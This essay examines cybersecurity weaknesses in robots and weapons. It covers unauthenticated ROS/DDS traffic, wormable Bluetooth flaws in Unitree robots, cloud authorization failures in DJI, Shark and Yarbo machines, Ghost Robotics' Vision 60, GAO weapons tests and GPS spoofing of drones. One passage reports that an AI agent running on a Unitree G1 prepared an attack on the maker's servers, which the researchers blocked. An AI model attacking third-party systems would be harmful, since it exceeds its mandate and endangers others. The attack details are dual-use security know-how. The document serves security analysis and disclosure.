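Many developers build robots with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free collection of tools and libraries that runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. A robot built with ROS runs many small programs called nodes. One node might read the camera, another might work out where the robot is, and another might drive the wheels. Nodes publish messages under named topics, and other nodes subscribe to the topics they need. The wheel node subscribes to a topic for speed commands and normally acts on any command published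 there, without checking which node sent it.

The original ROS had no built-in authentication. Its successor, ROS 2, usually delivers messages through a separate standard, the Data Distribution Service (DDS). DDS has an extension that checks who is sending messages and encrypts their contents, but developers have to switch it on.

ROS and DDS serve the same role in a robot as the CAN bus does in a car, but they leave the robot more exposed in one respect. An attacker has to compromise something wired to a car's CAN bus before sending messages on it, while ROS and DDS messages can travel over ordinary computer networks. Unless the maker isolates the robot's internal traffic, someone who joins the same Wi-Fi network may be able to publish a speed command directly.

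Mobile Industrial Robots, a Danish company whose machines carry loads around factories, left its robots open to attack in roughly this way. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271*, a public vulnerability record, says that the robots exposed their ROS messages on every network connection, wired and wireless. An attacker could get full access to the messages by plugging in a cable, or by radio with the help of a second flaw. Because the company had built the robots' operation around ROS, this access gave the attacker control of the whole robot. According to the record, the cause was a bad set-up and configuring ROS properly would help, so the weakness, though common in ROS robots, is avoidable.

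The most thoroughly documented case involves the Go2, a robot dog made by Unitree, a Chinese company that also makes humanoid robots. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes how he and a fellow researcher attacked it. One DDS topic was meant to let owners load their own programs onto the robot. According to *CVE-2026-27509* (NVD, 2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the robot did not check who was publishing on that topic. Anyone on the same network could therefore load a program, which ran with full privileges when somebody pressed a button on the handheld controller.

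The two researchers found this flaw two days after the robot arrived, while Valasek and Miller had needed a year to decode the messages in two cars. The comparison is a little unfair, because hobbyists had already unlocked the Go2's software and published tools for it, and Laflamme started from their work. But people who study robots share software and methods, which attackers can also use.

Unitree's newer firmware stopped the attack on the consumer model by hiding the topic, but it left the faulty code in place. On the day Laflamme learned that the attack no longer worked, he and his colleague found another route to that code by altering a database in Unitree's phone app.

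Unitree's humanoid, the G1, has the same kind of internal traffic. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that its DDS messages were unencrypted, so someone on the local network could listen to them. On the G1 EDU, a version for researchers and developers, outsiders could also send messages through a bridge from the network into DDS that required no login, according to *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE. Valasek and Miller had to replace a chip's firmware to get their messages into the Jeep's internal network, whereas the G1 EDU's bridge already passed messages for anyone who connected.

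### Bluetooth, and robots that infect robots

A new robot usually has no keyboard, so its owner has to give it the Wi-Fi password some other way. On Unitree's robots, a phone sends the password over Bluetooth. During setup, the robot has to accept messages from a device it has never connected to, with little means of telling the owner's phone from a passer-by's.

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in this set-up process. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported that the flaw let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of the robot's computer, on two models of robot dog and two of humanoid. The attack relied on two errors. The robots encrypted the Bluetooth messages, but every unit used the same secret keys, so anyone who extracted them from one robot had the keys to all of them. The robots also did not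 check the Wi-Fi details they received, so a sender could hide instructions in them.

One flaw affected such different machines because they share software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) traces the firmware of all Unitree models to a single codebase, MIT Cheetah. A buyer might choose both a robot dog and a humanoid to protect against common-mode failure, but in this case the two would have failed together.

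Makris and Finisterre also said that the flaw was "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could automatically find and infect others within Bluetooth range. In 2026 Laflamme tested this kind of spread with a different set of flaws on the G1 EDU. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the robot accepted the opening exchange without Bluetooth pairing but then required a secret key specific to that robot. Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. An attacker with the key could then exploit an error in the Wi-Fi code to take over the computer that controlled the robot's walking.

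Laflamme passed the attack from one G1 to another in the same room and tested only those two robots. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* describes a scenario in which it spreads through a warehouse or campus with dozens of them. An outbreak like that would depend on how many vulnerable robots are within radio range of each other, and few places have dozens of humanoids. The attack also needed Unitree's servers to give an account keys for robots it did not own, which they no longer do.

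### One owner's credentials, thousands of machines

Makers of household robots, like carmakers, generally let owners control their machines through an app that sends commands via the company's servers. In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. Using an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token that identified him as its owner. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. His token was genuine, but the servers failed to check which vacuum it belonged to.

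He could see through the vacuums' cameras, listen through their microphones and collect floor plans of their owners' homes. He could also drive them, and he told reporters that he had tried this with a friend, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* notes that the encryption of the vacuums' communications was intact. Encryption didn't help because it protected the data from eavesdroppers only on the way to the server, and the server then sent the data to the wrong person.

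Shark's robot vacuums had a similar fault. Each used a digital certificate to identify itself to Amazon's cloud service, but the certificates' permissions were so broad that one taken from a single vacuum could be used to command others in the same region of the service. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the first to control the second, the only machine he took over. He then monitored one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of these belonged to devices that replied in a way associated with the command feature, which gives an estimate of how many he might have been able to control.

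The closest case to the Jeep involves a robot lawnmower. In 2026 Makris, who had worked on the Unitree flaws, found that he could get into the servers of the mower's maker, Yarbo, and see about 11,000 of its machines. Sims reports in *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network* that Makris needed only a robot's serial number to drive it and watch through its camera, and that he could restart it even while its owner was using the emergency stop. All units had the same administrator password.

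Sean Hollister, a reporter for *The Verge*, tested the claim by lying on the ground in front of one of the robot lawnmowers. Makris, who was on another continent nearly 6,000 miles away, drove the 200-pound machine onto him. Landymore's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* quotes Hollister as saying it was "climbing up my chest". The machine is built to carry blades, but Hollister had agreed to the test and Makris was careful. The test still demonstrates a takeover more directly than any other robot case described here.

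Connections to a maker's servers also carry data out. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sent a status report to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator. The reports they captured contained battery readings, joint temperatures and a list of running programs. Mayoral-Vilches writes in a longer account that the robot also transmitted sound and pictures, but the joint paper says the inspection was too limited to confirm this. The robot did have the equipment to do so. The team also had an AI agent on the G1 look for ways to attack Unitree's servers. The agent prepared an attack, but the team did not let it go ahead.

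### Which flaws got fixed

Robot makers, like carmakers, repair their servers faster than the machines they sell. Unitree added the missing ownership check about two months after Laflamme found the problem. The fixes inside its robots have been slower or less certain, and some depend on the owner to act.

| Robot | What researchers could control | What they could view or read | State of the fix |
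|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, 2025–26 | The robot's computer, by loading programs onto it | Not the aim of the attack | Patches in February 2026; the EDU version will probably stay open |
| Unitree G1, 2025 | The robot's computer, over Bluetooth | Internal messages and status reports | The flaw had persisted through successive firmware versions when the researchers wrote |
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | The computer that runs its walking, and a second robot nearby | Cameras, through the same computer | Server fixed by early August 2026; September firmware reportedly blocks the rest |
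| DJI Romo, 2026 | Driving, tested with a friend | Cameras, microphones, floor plans | DJI says it fixed the flaw; other concerns remained at the time |
| Shark vacuums, 2026 | A second vacuum that the researcher owned | Camera on some models, home map, Wi-Fi password | Server fixed in July 2026 |
| Yarbo mower, 2026 | Driving, including onto a volunteer | Camera, location, Wi-Fi password | Partly fixed; the maker keeps its own remote access |

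Several of these entries need qualification. According to DroneDJ, DJI says that nobody appears to have misused customers' data, but SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* mentions a remaining way to see video without the security PIN. Laflamme has not tested the September firmware for the G1 EDU himself. The Go2 flaw will probably remain in the EDU version because buyers of that version want to program the robot, and a robot that readily accepts its owner's programs is harder to secure against other people's.

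At first, if an owner changed the shared password, Yarbo's next update restored the old one. The company has since reset passwords and moved to separate credentials for each machine. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?* reports that Yarbo would not remove its own remote access, though it promised tighter controls and a log of who uses it. That access may be useful for repairs, but it may still let anyone who compromises Yarbo reach its customers' mowers.

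Attackers can use updates themselves to break in, as they did on the Jeep. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) says that someone could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would still accept them as genuine. This apparently applied to the company's whole range as of February 2026. An attacker would also have to get the altered update onto a robot, and nobody had published a way to do that.

Robots can also become less secure as their software ages. The G1 that Mayoral-Vilches audited in September 2025 ran a version of ROS 2 that had gone out of support in May 2023, so its owners could expect no further official security fixes for that software. He also cites a review that found robot makers left known flaws unfixed for several years on average. Unitree and Shark were much quicker in 2026, so the average may be falling, at least for companies that researchers are watching.

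### Counting the flaws

On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. It built the database with VicOne, a security company that exhibited protective products for robots that week, according to Head Topics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises the group's first analysis, which covers data up to November 16.

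Of 1,134 records that the group assessed, 897, or 79 percent, describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, for instance by Bluetooth. Only 8 require touching the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require the attacker to have some access already, such as an account on the machine. Only 255 of the records are specific to robots, so these figures are weaker evidence about robots than they seem.

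An attacker could exploit 167 of those 255 flaws, about two-thirds, over a network without a login or any action from the user. This is the most useful number in the analysis because the Jeep's open service was exposed in the same way. Just under half of the 255 flaws (127) have a confirmed fix, compared with 90 percent for AI software. Some of the others may have been fixed without an announcement. When a company repairs its own servers, owners have nothing to install and outsiders may have little to record.

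The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but it stresses that this is its own assessment and that nobody has proved that the attacks work. Each record describes a flaw rather than a robot, so one careless manufacturer with a popular product can account for many records.

### How far the comparison holds

All of this evidence comes from people who looked for flaws and found them. Researchers who fail to break into a robot seldom publish the attempt, so most robots could be secure even though two-thirds of published flaws require no login. A list of vulnerabilities therefore cannot be used to calculate the share of robots that are vulnerable. It can show that the four features occur in robots from several makers and that attackers can use them, which is all the inference from cars requires.

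The G1 audit partly answers the worry about selection, because Mayoral-Vilches called the robot's security probably the most elaborate he had seen in a commercial robot. The G1 changed its passwords at every start and protected its settings with two layers of encryption. Every G1 used the same key for the outer layer, and his team recovered it in less than 0.02 seconds, but they did not break the inner layer. If a robot with better protection than its competitors was still open to attack by anyone within Bluetooth range, the competitors are unlikely to be safer. His ranking deserves some caution, though, because his employer, Alias Robotics, sells robot security. He also credits the G1 in his comparison with having no secrets built into its software, which contradicts his own discovery of the key.

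Criminals seem to have left robots alone, which is harder for people alarmed about robot security to explain. Mayoral-Vilches quotes an earlier survey's finding that "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks have targeted humanoids to date". Radical Notion's *openrobotics robot operating system Vulnerabilities*, an aggregator's page, lists 33 flaws in ROS since 2020. Working exploits are public for 22 of them, yet none appears in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the exploits are free to download. There may be little money in hijacking a robot, or few people may be checking whether it happens.

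Most robots are also slower than cars, so a hacker could usually do less harm by crashing one. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, bumps into walls in normal use. Speed matters less when a robot carries something dangerous. The robot used to kill a man in Dallas did not need to be fast, because the explosive on its arm did the harm.

The attacks also differ in range. Someone attacking a G1 over Bluetooth has to be near it, whereas the Jeep could be attacked from another state. The mower and the vacuums could be attacked from anywhere in the world because their makers had connected them to the internet. A robot with no cloud service lacks the exposure that led to the largest of these cases.

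Standardisation probably makes robots easier to attack. Nearly all cars have a CAN bus, but the codes for braking or steering vary between models. ROS and DDS, by contrast, are publicly documented, and what an attacker learns on one robot that uses them is more likely to apply to another. Public documentation also lets more people look for flaws and share fixes, but a fix protects only the robots whose makers install it.

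Cars have clearly been ahead of robots in regulation. The Jeep story led to a recall within days, and nothing comparable followed the Yarbo demonstration. The gap may narrow in Europe. Head Topics reports that from January 20, 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require that malicious interference with the controls of a machine, including a robot, does not lead to a dangerous situation. To comply, a maker would have to do more than promise better passwords, but it is unknown how strictly regulators will apply the rule.

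The last objection is that the recent cases mainly involve vacuums, mowers and Unitree's relatively cheap robots, and companies that compete on price have less to spend on security. Factory robots give some indication of whether products sold to businesses are more secure. In 2026 a researcher at the security company Claroty found a flaw in the software of Universal Robots' collaborative arms that let an attacker run commands on the controller without logging in. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The headline of TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* mentions malware, but the article describes no attack, and US authorities knew of none.

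The arms were safer than the score suggests. An attacker had to reach a particular service over the network, the customer had to have switched that service on, and company firewalls normally block direct access from the internet. But the arms had the same sort of flaw as the cheap robots. Their safety depended on the network around them, and a single infected office computer inside the firewall could remove that protection.

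More expensive robots are not necessarily more secure, although they may be kept in better-guarded places. These cases provide the least evidence about robots that leave the building and whose buyers insist on security, and an army would describe its own robots this way. But Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces, let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi steer it without a login, according to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*.

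## Whether military drones and weapons are better protected

People who build or buy weapons respond to the evidence from cars and commercial robots by arguing that a weapon is not a consumer product. Armies encrypt their radio links, keep weapons on closed networks, vet their suppliers and keep their designs secret. Sammy Azdoufal could study his DJI vacuum at home, but a hobbyist cannot buy a cruise missile to study. If these four protections work, the third premise is false, and the hacking of a robot lawnmower is not evidence that an armed robot can be hacked.

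The claim that military weapons are better protected has some expert support. In *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, the security researcher Olejnik quotes a report from the French military academy Saint-Cyr, which found that weapons have "very few points of access", partly because they "use atypical technologies". An attacker who knows Linux and Wi-Fi well may know nothing about the processor in a missile. Olejnik agrees that attackers would struggle to reach such a system, but he also thinks that weapons almost certainly contain vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit only if they gained access.

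### The Vision 60

The Vision 60, the robot dog that INCIBE found open to anyone on its internal Wi-Fi, is the best-documented test of whether military robots are better protected. It costs around $160,000, according to Steinberg (2026) in *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, so a low price can't explain its security problems. Kenneally (2023), the chief executive of its maker, Ghost Robotics, told a congressional subcommittee that many branches of the US Defense Department used the robot and that it guarded the perimeters of eight Air Force bases.

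The US Army has also put a rifle on the Vision 60. The War Zone's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones* described a demonstration at Fort Drum, New York, in the summer of 2024. That September, the Army tested an armed Vision 60 in Saudi Arabia, where its gun fired at several stationary ground targets, a spokesman told Military.com for *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024). The Aviationist's *Robot Dogs, UGVs and Apaches Downing Drones with Hellfires* (2024) said it was unknown how much the gun did without a person. The Army has said that experiments like these do not necessarily lead to a purchase, so the armed version is best considered a prototype.

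Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 robot isn't protected by a secret design or unusual technology. The company sells the same robot to builders, factories and universities. *Versatility in Motion* lists a Samsung tablet as the controller, an Nvidia computer, and Wi-Fi and mobile connections. The robot works with ROS, ROS 2 and MAVLink, a publicly documented format for sending commands to drones. US export rules treat it as an industrial robot and don't restrict it as they do arms.

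Campazas-Vega, Álvarez-Aparicio and colleagues at the University of León in Spain examined a military robot in their laboratory. Their paper, *Procedimiento de auditoría de ciberseguridad para sistemas autónomos* (2025), compares it with three civilian machines: Unitree's A1 robot dog, a Universal Robots arm, and Pepper, a sociable robot for places like schools and hospitals. The military robot had much the same weaknesses as the others. Its control interface required no login by default and did not encrypt its traffic. It ran a version of ROS 2 whose support ended in 2021, with the security extension switched off. The team sent false messages that changed internal values governing how the robot walked.

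INCIBE published three of the Vision 60's flaws in October 2025 and three more in July 2026. They differ in how close an attacker has to get:

| Flaw | Access needed | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands sent without encryption or authentication (2025) | A connection over Wi-Fi or the mobile network, and a chance to record real commands | Pose as the operator's tablet and take full control |
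| Unprotected sockets on the body (2025) | Physical contact with the robot | Join its internal network and read its data |
| Login details stored in the operator's app (2025) | The app, and a place within Wi-Fi range | Take full control of the robot's computer |
| No login on the control page (2026) | A connection to the robot's internal Wi-Fi | Watch the cameras, steer, and trigger the emergency stop |
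| Hidden second session (2026) | A modified app, while the real operator is connected | Watch live video and partly control the robot, unnoticed |
| Operator shut out (2026) | A connection to the local network | Disconnect the operator and block attempts to regain control |

Most of these attacks require the attacker to be nearby or to control something nearby, which rules out anything like the lawnmower that Makris drove from another continent. This limit gives less protection to a robot that patrols a fence, because an intruder at the fence may well be within radio range. The first flaw could be exploited from farther away, since the robot also accepts commands over the mobile network. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) rates its severity 9.2 out of 10, but notes that an attack depends on conditions the attacker does not fully control.

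The last flaw would matter most on an armed robot, because an attacker who disconnects the supervisor leaves the weapon with no human on the loop.

Sources disagree about whether Ghost Robotics has fixed the 2026 flaws. The aggregator vuln.today lists a patch from the company, but INCIBE states that no solution has been reported, and Modern Robotics & A.I. was still quoting that statement on December 4, 2026. The confusion probably arose because INCIBE tagged the link to its own advisory "patch" in the official record of one flaw, even though the same record includes the statement that there is no solution. An automated service that collects such tags would then list a patch that nobody has announced. Ghost Robotics may have repaired its customers' robots privately, but no fix for any of the six flaws has been publicly confirmed. US authorities knew of no attacks using the most serious 2025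 flaw or the lockout flaw when the records came out.

No one has shown that the Army's armed robots ran the same software in the same configuration. The robot accepts external radios, so an army could attach its own encrypted one, though it would also have to close the built-in Wi-Fi. It is also unclear whether someone who took control of the robot could fire its gun. The turret may have had its own command link, in which case the attacker could walk the rifle into a crowd but not fire it. If the turret received commands through the robot's internal network, the attacker might be able to fire it too.

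Some civilian robots appear to have better protection. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Security* (2025) describes a warehouse robot that encrypts its stored data, requires encrypted connections, and keeps its disk locked if it detects tampering with its software. Sabouri (2026) notes in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* that the company also gives each Spot robot dog its own cryptographic keys. These descriptions rest largely on the company's own documents. Still, Sabouri's survey rates protections for communications as mature enough for use in the field, so Ghost Robotics could have used existing ones. Campazas-Vega and colleagues recommended turning on ROS 2's existing security extension.

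### What the Pentagon's testers achieved

The security of a commercial robot dog may be a poor guide to the security of a fighter jet. The best public evidence about larger weapons comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests in which Defense Department teams simulated enemy cyberattacks on major weapons still in development. Between 2012 and 2017, the teams routinely found mission-threatening flaws in nearly all the systems.

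The testers took control relatively easily and went largely unnoticed. OODA Loop (2018) recounts that two people got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Checking In On the GAO Report. Yeah, That One…* quotes GAO's finding that some operators could not respond effectively to the intrusions. In one test, the operators did not suspect an attack because their system often crashed anyway.

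GAO did not name the weapons, for secrecy, so outsiders cannot tell what "full control" meant in each case. It may have meant launching a missile, or only running the computer that displays the missile's status. One weapon did better than the rest and kept out remote attackers, but it did not stop insiders or people nearby. This fits Olejnik's view, because distance protected the weapon despite its flaws.

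Clark, in *Document*, notes that officials in charge of the weapons were confident their systems were secure. They dismissed some test results as unrealistic. *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity* (Chitikila, 2019), a presentation by a GAO manager, lists discounting results, pointing to existing controls and not understanding the threat among the obstacles to improvement.

The officials' objection was fair in some cases, because a team that starts inside the network skips the hardest part of a real attack. But GAO found that testers often succeeded with basic techniques, and a hostile state would have better tools and much more time. The tests were also short and limited, so they probably missed flaws.

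The Pentagon's tests during weapons development are supposed to find problems while engineers can still fix them, but one programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Weapons are also hard to patch. GAO, in a passage Olejnik quotes, pointed out that a faulty patch is inconvenient in an email system but could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile. Engineers therefore have good reason to test each patch slowly, and the flaw stays open while they do.

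GAO concluded that the department probably had "an entire generation of systems" designed without adequate attention to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018). GAO also thought the known flaws were likely a small fraction of the total because the department had not tested everything. The report is now eight years old, and when it came out the department had already begun to update its policies and test more. But weapons stay in service for decades, so many of the systems designed in those years are still in use or only now entering service.

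The auditors were also sceptical of closed networks. GAO said that an "air-gapped" weapon, one with no direct internet connection, can still receive data from USB devices and compact discs. A weapon may also be connected to an electrical system that is on the public internet, or share a network with less protected logistics and personnel computers. GAO compared the problem to the Jeep hack. An air gap still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to get data into the weapon and then keep some way of reaching it.

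The National Security Agency was not responsible for reviewing most weapons for vulnerabilities, though its officials told GAO that they would advise a programme if asked.

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), had been reporting similar problems for years. It tested more than 40 systems for its 2014 report and found outdated software, unnecessary network services and weak passwords, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It also found that participation by local and higher-level defenders had notably improved. Three years later, its tests again found vulnerable networks and weapons, with persistent patching problems, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report*. These problems are common in office computers, which makes it harder to believe that exotic technology keeps attackers out.

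Newer findings are harder to obtain, and the ability of DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, to produce them is in doubt. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that the office had admitted testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against threats including cyberattacks and artificial intelligence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut its staff in May 2025. The office still reports every year, most recently in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which an acting director signed in March.

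From January to June 2026, GAO audited the effects of the cuts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It found that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). This includes oversight of weapons on a fast track that skips much of the usual purchasing process. GAO's annual weapons assessment found that more of the largest programmes were using that track. With fewer testers and faster purchases, a shorter list of published flaws could reflect less testing rather than fewer flaws.

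### Attacks and leaks outside the laboratory

Four well-known incidents give some idea of what has happened outside authorized tests, and each relates to a protection that armies say they have.

In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to intercept live, unencrypted video from US Predator drones. American forces had found recordings of the video on a captured militant's laptop the year before. Officials had known about the weakness since the war in Bosnia in the 1990s, but had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it.

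US officials confirmed the interception and said they had no evidence that the militants had controlled a drone or interfered with its flight. The system was therefore compromised but not taken over, as when the stranger watched the police robot's video. The interception could still have led to deaths or saved militants' lives, because someone who can see what a drone sees knows when to hide. The repair was slow, and in 2012 *Wired* reported that at most about half of the Predators and their larger successors, the Reapers, had fully encrypted transmissions.

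The second incident happened on a closed network. In September 2011 the US Air Force detected malicious software on computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews flew drones over Afghanistan and other war zones. *Wired* reported that the software recorded the pilots' keystrokes. The Air Force confirmed the infection but disputed that description. It said the program was a common one for stealing login details, more a nuisance than a threat, and was on a support network separate from the flight controls. The software had been found on portable drives that staff used to carry data between systems, the sort of route GAO later warned about. Nobody has shown that an attacker aimed it at the base or gained control of an aircraft. An accidental infection may be more worrying than a targeted one, since it would mean that the closed network could not keep out even common malware.

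The third came through a supplier. In July 2025 Russian developers said intruders had attacked the servers they used to distribute "1001", modified firmware that adapts DJI's civilian drones for military use. According to their account, reported by The Record, false messages appeared on the terminals technicians used to load the firmware, and the terminals then stopped working. The developers told users to disconnect the terminals and said the firmware itself was probably safe.

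The account of this incident comes from the victims and no outsider has confirmed it, so it counts as claimed. The victims had little reason to invent an embarrassing attack, but a strong reason to say that the firmware was clean. No evidence has emerged that the intruders took over any drones. They reportedly disrupted the supply of software, which slows an army down without giving the attacker a weapon. The route is still dangerous, because if intruders had replaced the firmware and the terminals had accepted it, technicians would have installed the attackers' code on drone after drone, and a trigger could have made all those drones fail at once.

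Attackers may have tried something similar on American weapons. Olejnik cites the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, which mentioned cases that "may have been unsuccessful attacks on critical weapons systems" by inserting malicious parts.

The fourth case is a warning rather than an attack. In a September 2025 memo, Gabriele Chiulli, the US Army's chief technology officer for a new battlefield command network, called an early prototype "very high risk". Anduril, Palantir, Microsoft and others were building the network to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. According to Reuters, Chiulli warned that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and one application had 25 serious flaws in its code.

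The memo is genuine, and the Army did not deny the problems, but there is a dispute over how long they lasted. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing vulnerabilities. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform. These replies are reasonable, since a prototype is the right place to find such problems, but accepting them means trusting the Army and its contractors to report on their own repairs. No one has reported an intruder on the network or a loss of control over any weapon.

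No outsider is known to have gained control of a weapon in any of the four incidents. Iran's disputed claim that it captured a US surveillance drone in 2011 with false GPS signals comes closer, but that aircraft was unarmed. The only publicly recorded cases of hackers taking full control of weapons were in authorised tests.

Armies can fairly cite this record in their favour, but secrecy makes it weaker evidence than the similar record for cars. A carmaker whose vehicles began to crash would have to explain the crashes to drivers, insurers and regulators. An army that lost control of a weapon would want to hide the loss, and so would the enemy who caused it, because publicity could prompt the army to fix the flaw.

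### Which weapons resemble commercial robots

The military machines most like civilian ones are the small drones and ground robots that armies buy in large numbers and build from civilian parts. The Russian firmware, for example, runs on ordinary drones from DJI, the maker of the Romo vacuum. According to The Aviationist, the US Marine Corps tested a Go1 robot dog in late 2023. The Go1 is made by Unitree, whose later machines shared one set of Bluetooth keys. Technology has also moved from military to civilian robots. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reported that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on designs that US military money had helped to develop.

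Most of the military reply does not hold for these machines. Their suppliers are numerous and often foreign, their software is public or widely shared, and an enemy can collect crashed ones from the battlefield and study them much as Laflamme studied his Go2. Encryption is the one protection an army can add fairly easily, but the army has to be willing to pay for it on a drone that may fly only once.

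Bombers and long-range missiles are hard for hackers to study. Few exist, guards surround them, much of their technology is unusual, and a foreign hacker cannot buy one to practise on. Some military software also has stronger defences than any commercial robot described so far, such as the mathematically verified code that engineers put in a research helicopter. But the evidence that access is limited is stronger than the evidence that these systems lack flaws. Olejnik describes a 2021 Pentagon briefing, since declassified, that disclosed cybersecurity risks in systems including a guided missile, a missile-warning system and the B-2 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons. He infers that the flaws were serious, perhaps enough for an enemy to take control, but the technical details remain secret, so the briefing cannot establish that.

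Command networks fall somewhere between the two. They are expensive and closely guarded, but contractors assemble them from commercial software, and armies want them to connect to as many systems as possible. An intruder there might reach many weapons without breaking into each one, just as Kaspersky's researchers reached a carmaker's whole fleet through its servers. Whether the intruder could fire them would depend on what orders the weapons accept from the network, and armies don't publish that.

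The third premise therefore holds firmly for cheap drones and weapons but only partly for expensive ones, which often have flaws but are hard for attackers to reach. Military spending is adding to the number of cheap systems. In 2026 the British government promised £5 billion for drones and autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Every new AI military drone creates a target for enemy hackers*. Graeme Stewart of Check Point, a computer security company, told the broadcaster that the military would have to protect these systems "at the same time" as it delivers them. His company could profit from that work, but the Vision 60 supports his point, because the robot reached armed forces before its maker required a password.

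## Deceiving a machine's sensors or corrupting its training

Encrypted links, closed networks and secret designs mostly keep intruders out. But a camera still takes in whatever is in front of it, and a satellite-navigation receiver has to accept signals from the open air, so an attacker can manipulate what these sensors pick up without a password. Attackers can also corrupt the training data months in advance, in which case they don't need to break into anything on the day of the attack.

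Both attacks have more effect on a machine that runs itself, because no person is there to doubt a false reading. An autopilot acts on the position it has calculated unless its designers gave it something to compare that position with and a rule for what to do when the two differ.

### Leading a receiver away

A GPS receiver works out its position by timing signals from several satellites. Civilian signals are unencrypted and follow a public format, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate them. It can also overpower them, because satellite signals are weak by the time they arrive. Military signals are encrypted and much harder to forge. A crude forgery makes the receiver's reported position jump, which software can detect. To avoid that jump, a careful attacker first matches the real signals, then gradually shifts the forged ones away from them once the receiver is following the stronger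 copy.

In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe sending false GPS signals to a drone at White Sands Missile Range in June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone was an unmodified Hornet Mini, about five feet long and similar to those that police forces used. It was hovering autonomously at 60 feet, and the transmitter stood on a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot descended to compensate, with a safety pilot ready to step in. The attack worked because, although the Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter, its software let the GPS reading of vertical speed influence its estimate of height.

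University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called the team's test the first known unequivocal demonstration that spoofing can commandeer a drone. The control was rough. To steer the drone, the attacker had to know its true position to within metres at every moment and estimate where the autopilot was trying to go. Shepard and colleagues concluded that fine control of a drone is difficult but making it crash is not. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build a transmitter like theirs with a year's work, and that a cheap signal simulator would be enough to disrupt a commercial drone's navigation.

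### Iran and the RQ-170

The Texas team began its account with a case from the previous December, when Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone, with little visible damage. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which forced it onto autopilot. He said they then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. He blamed the damage to its underside on a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places.

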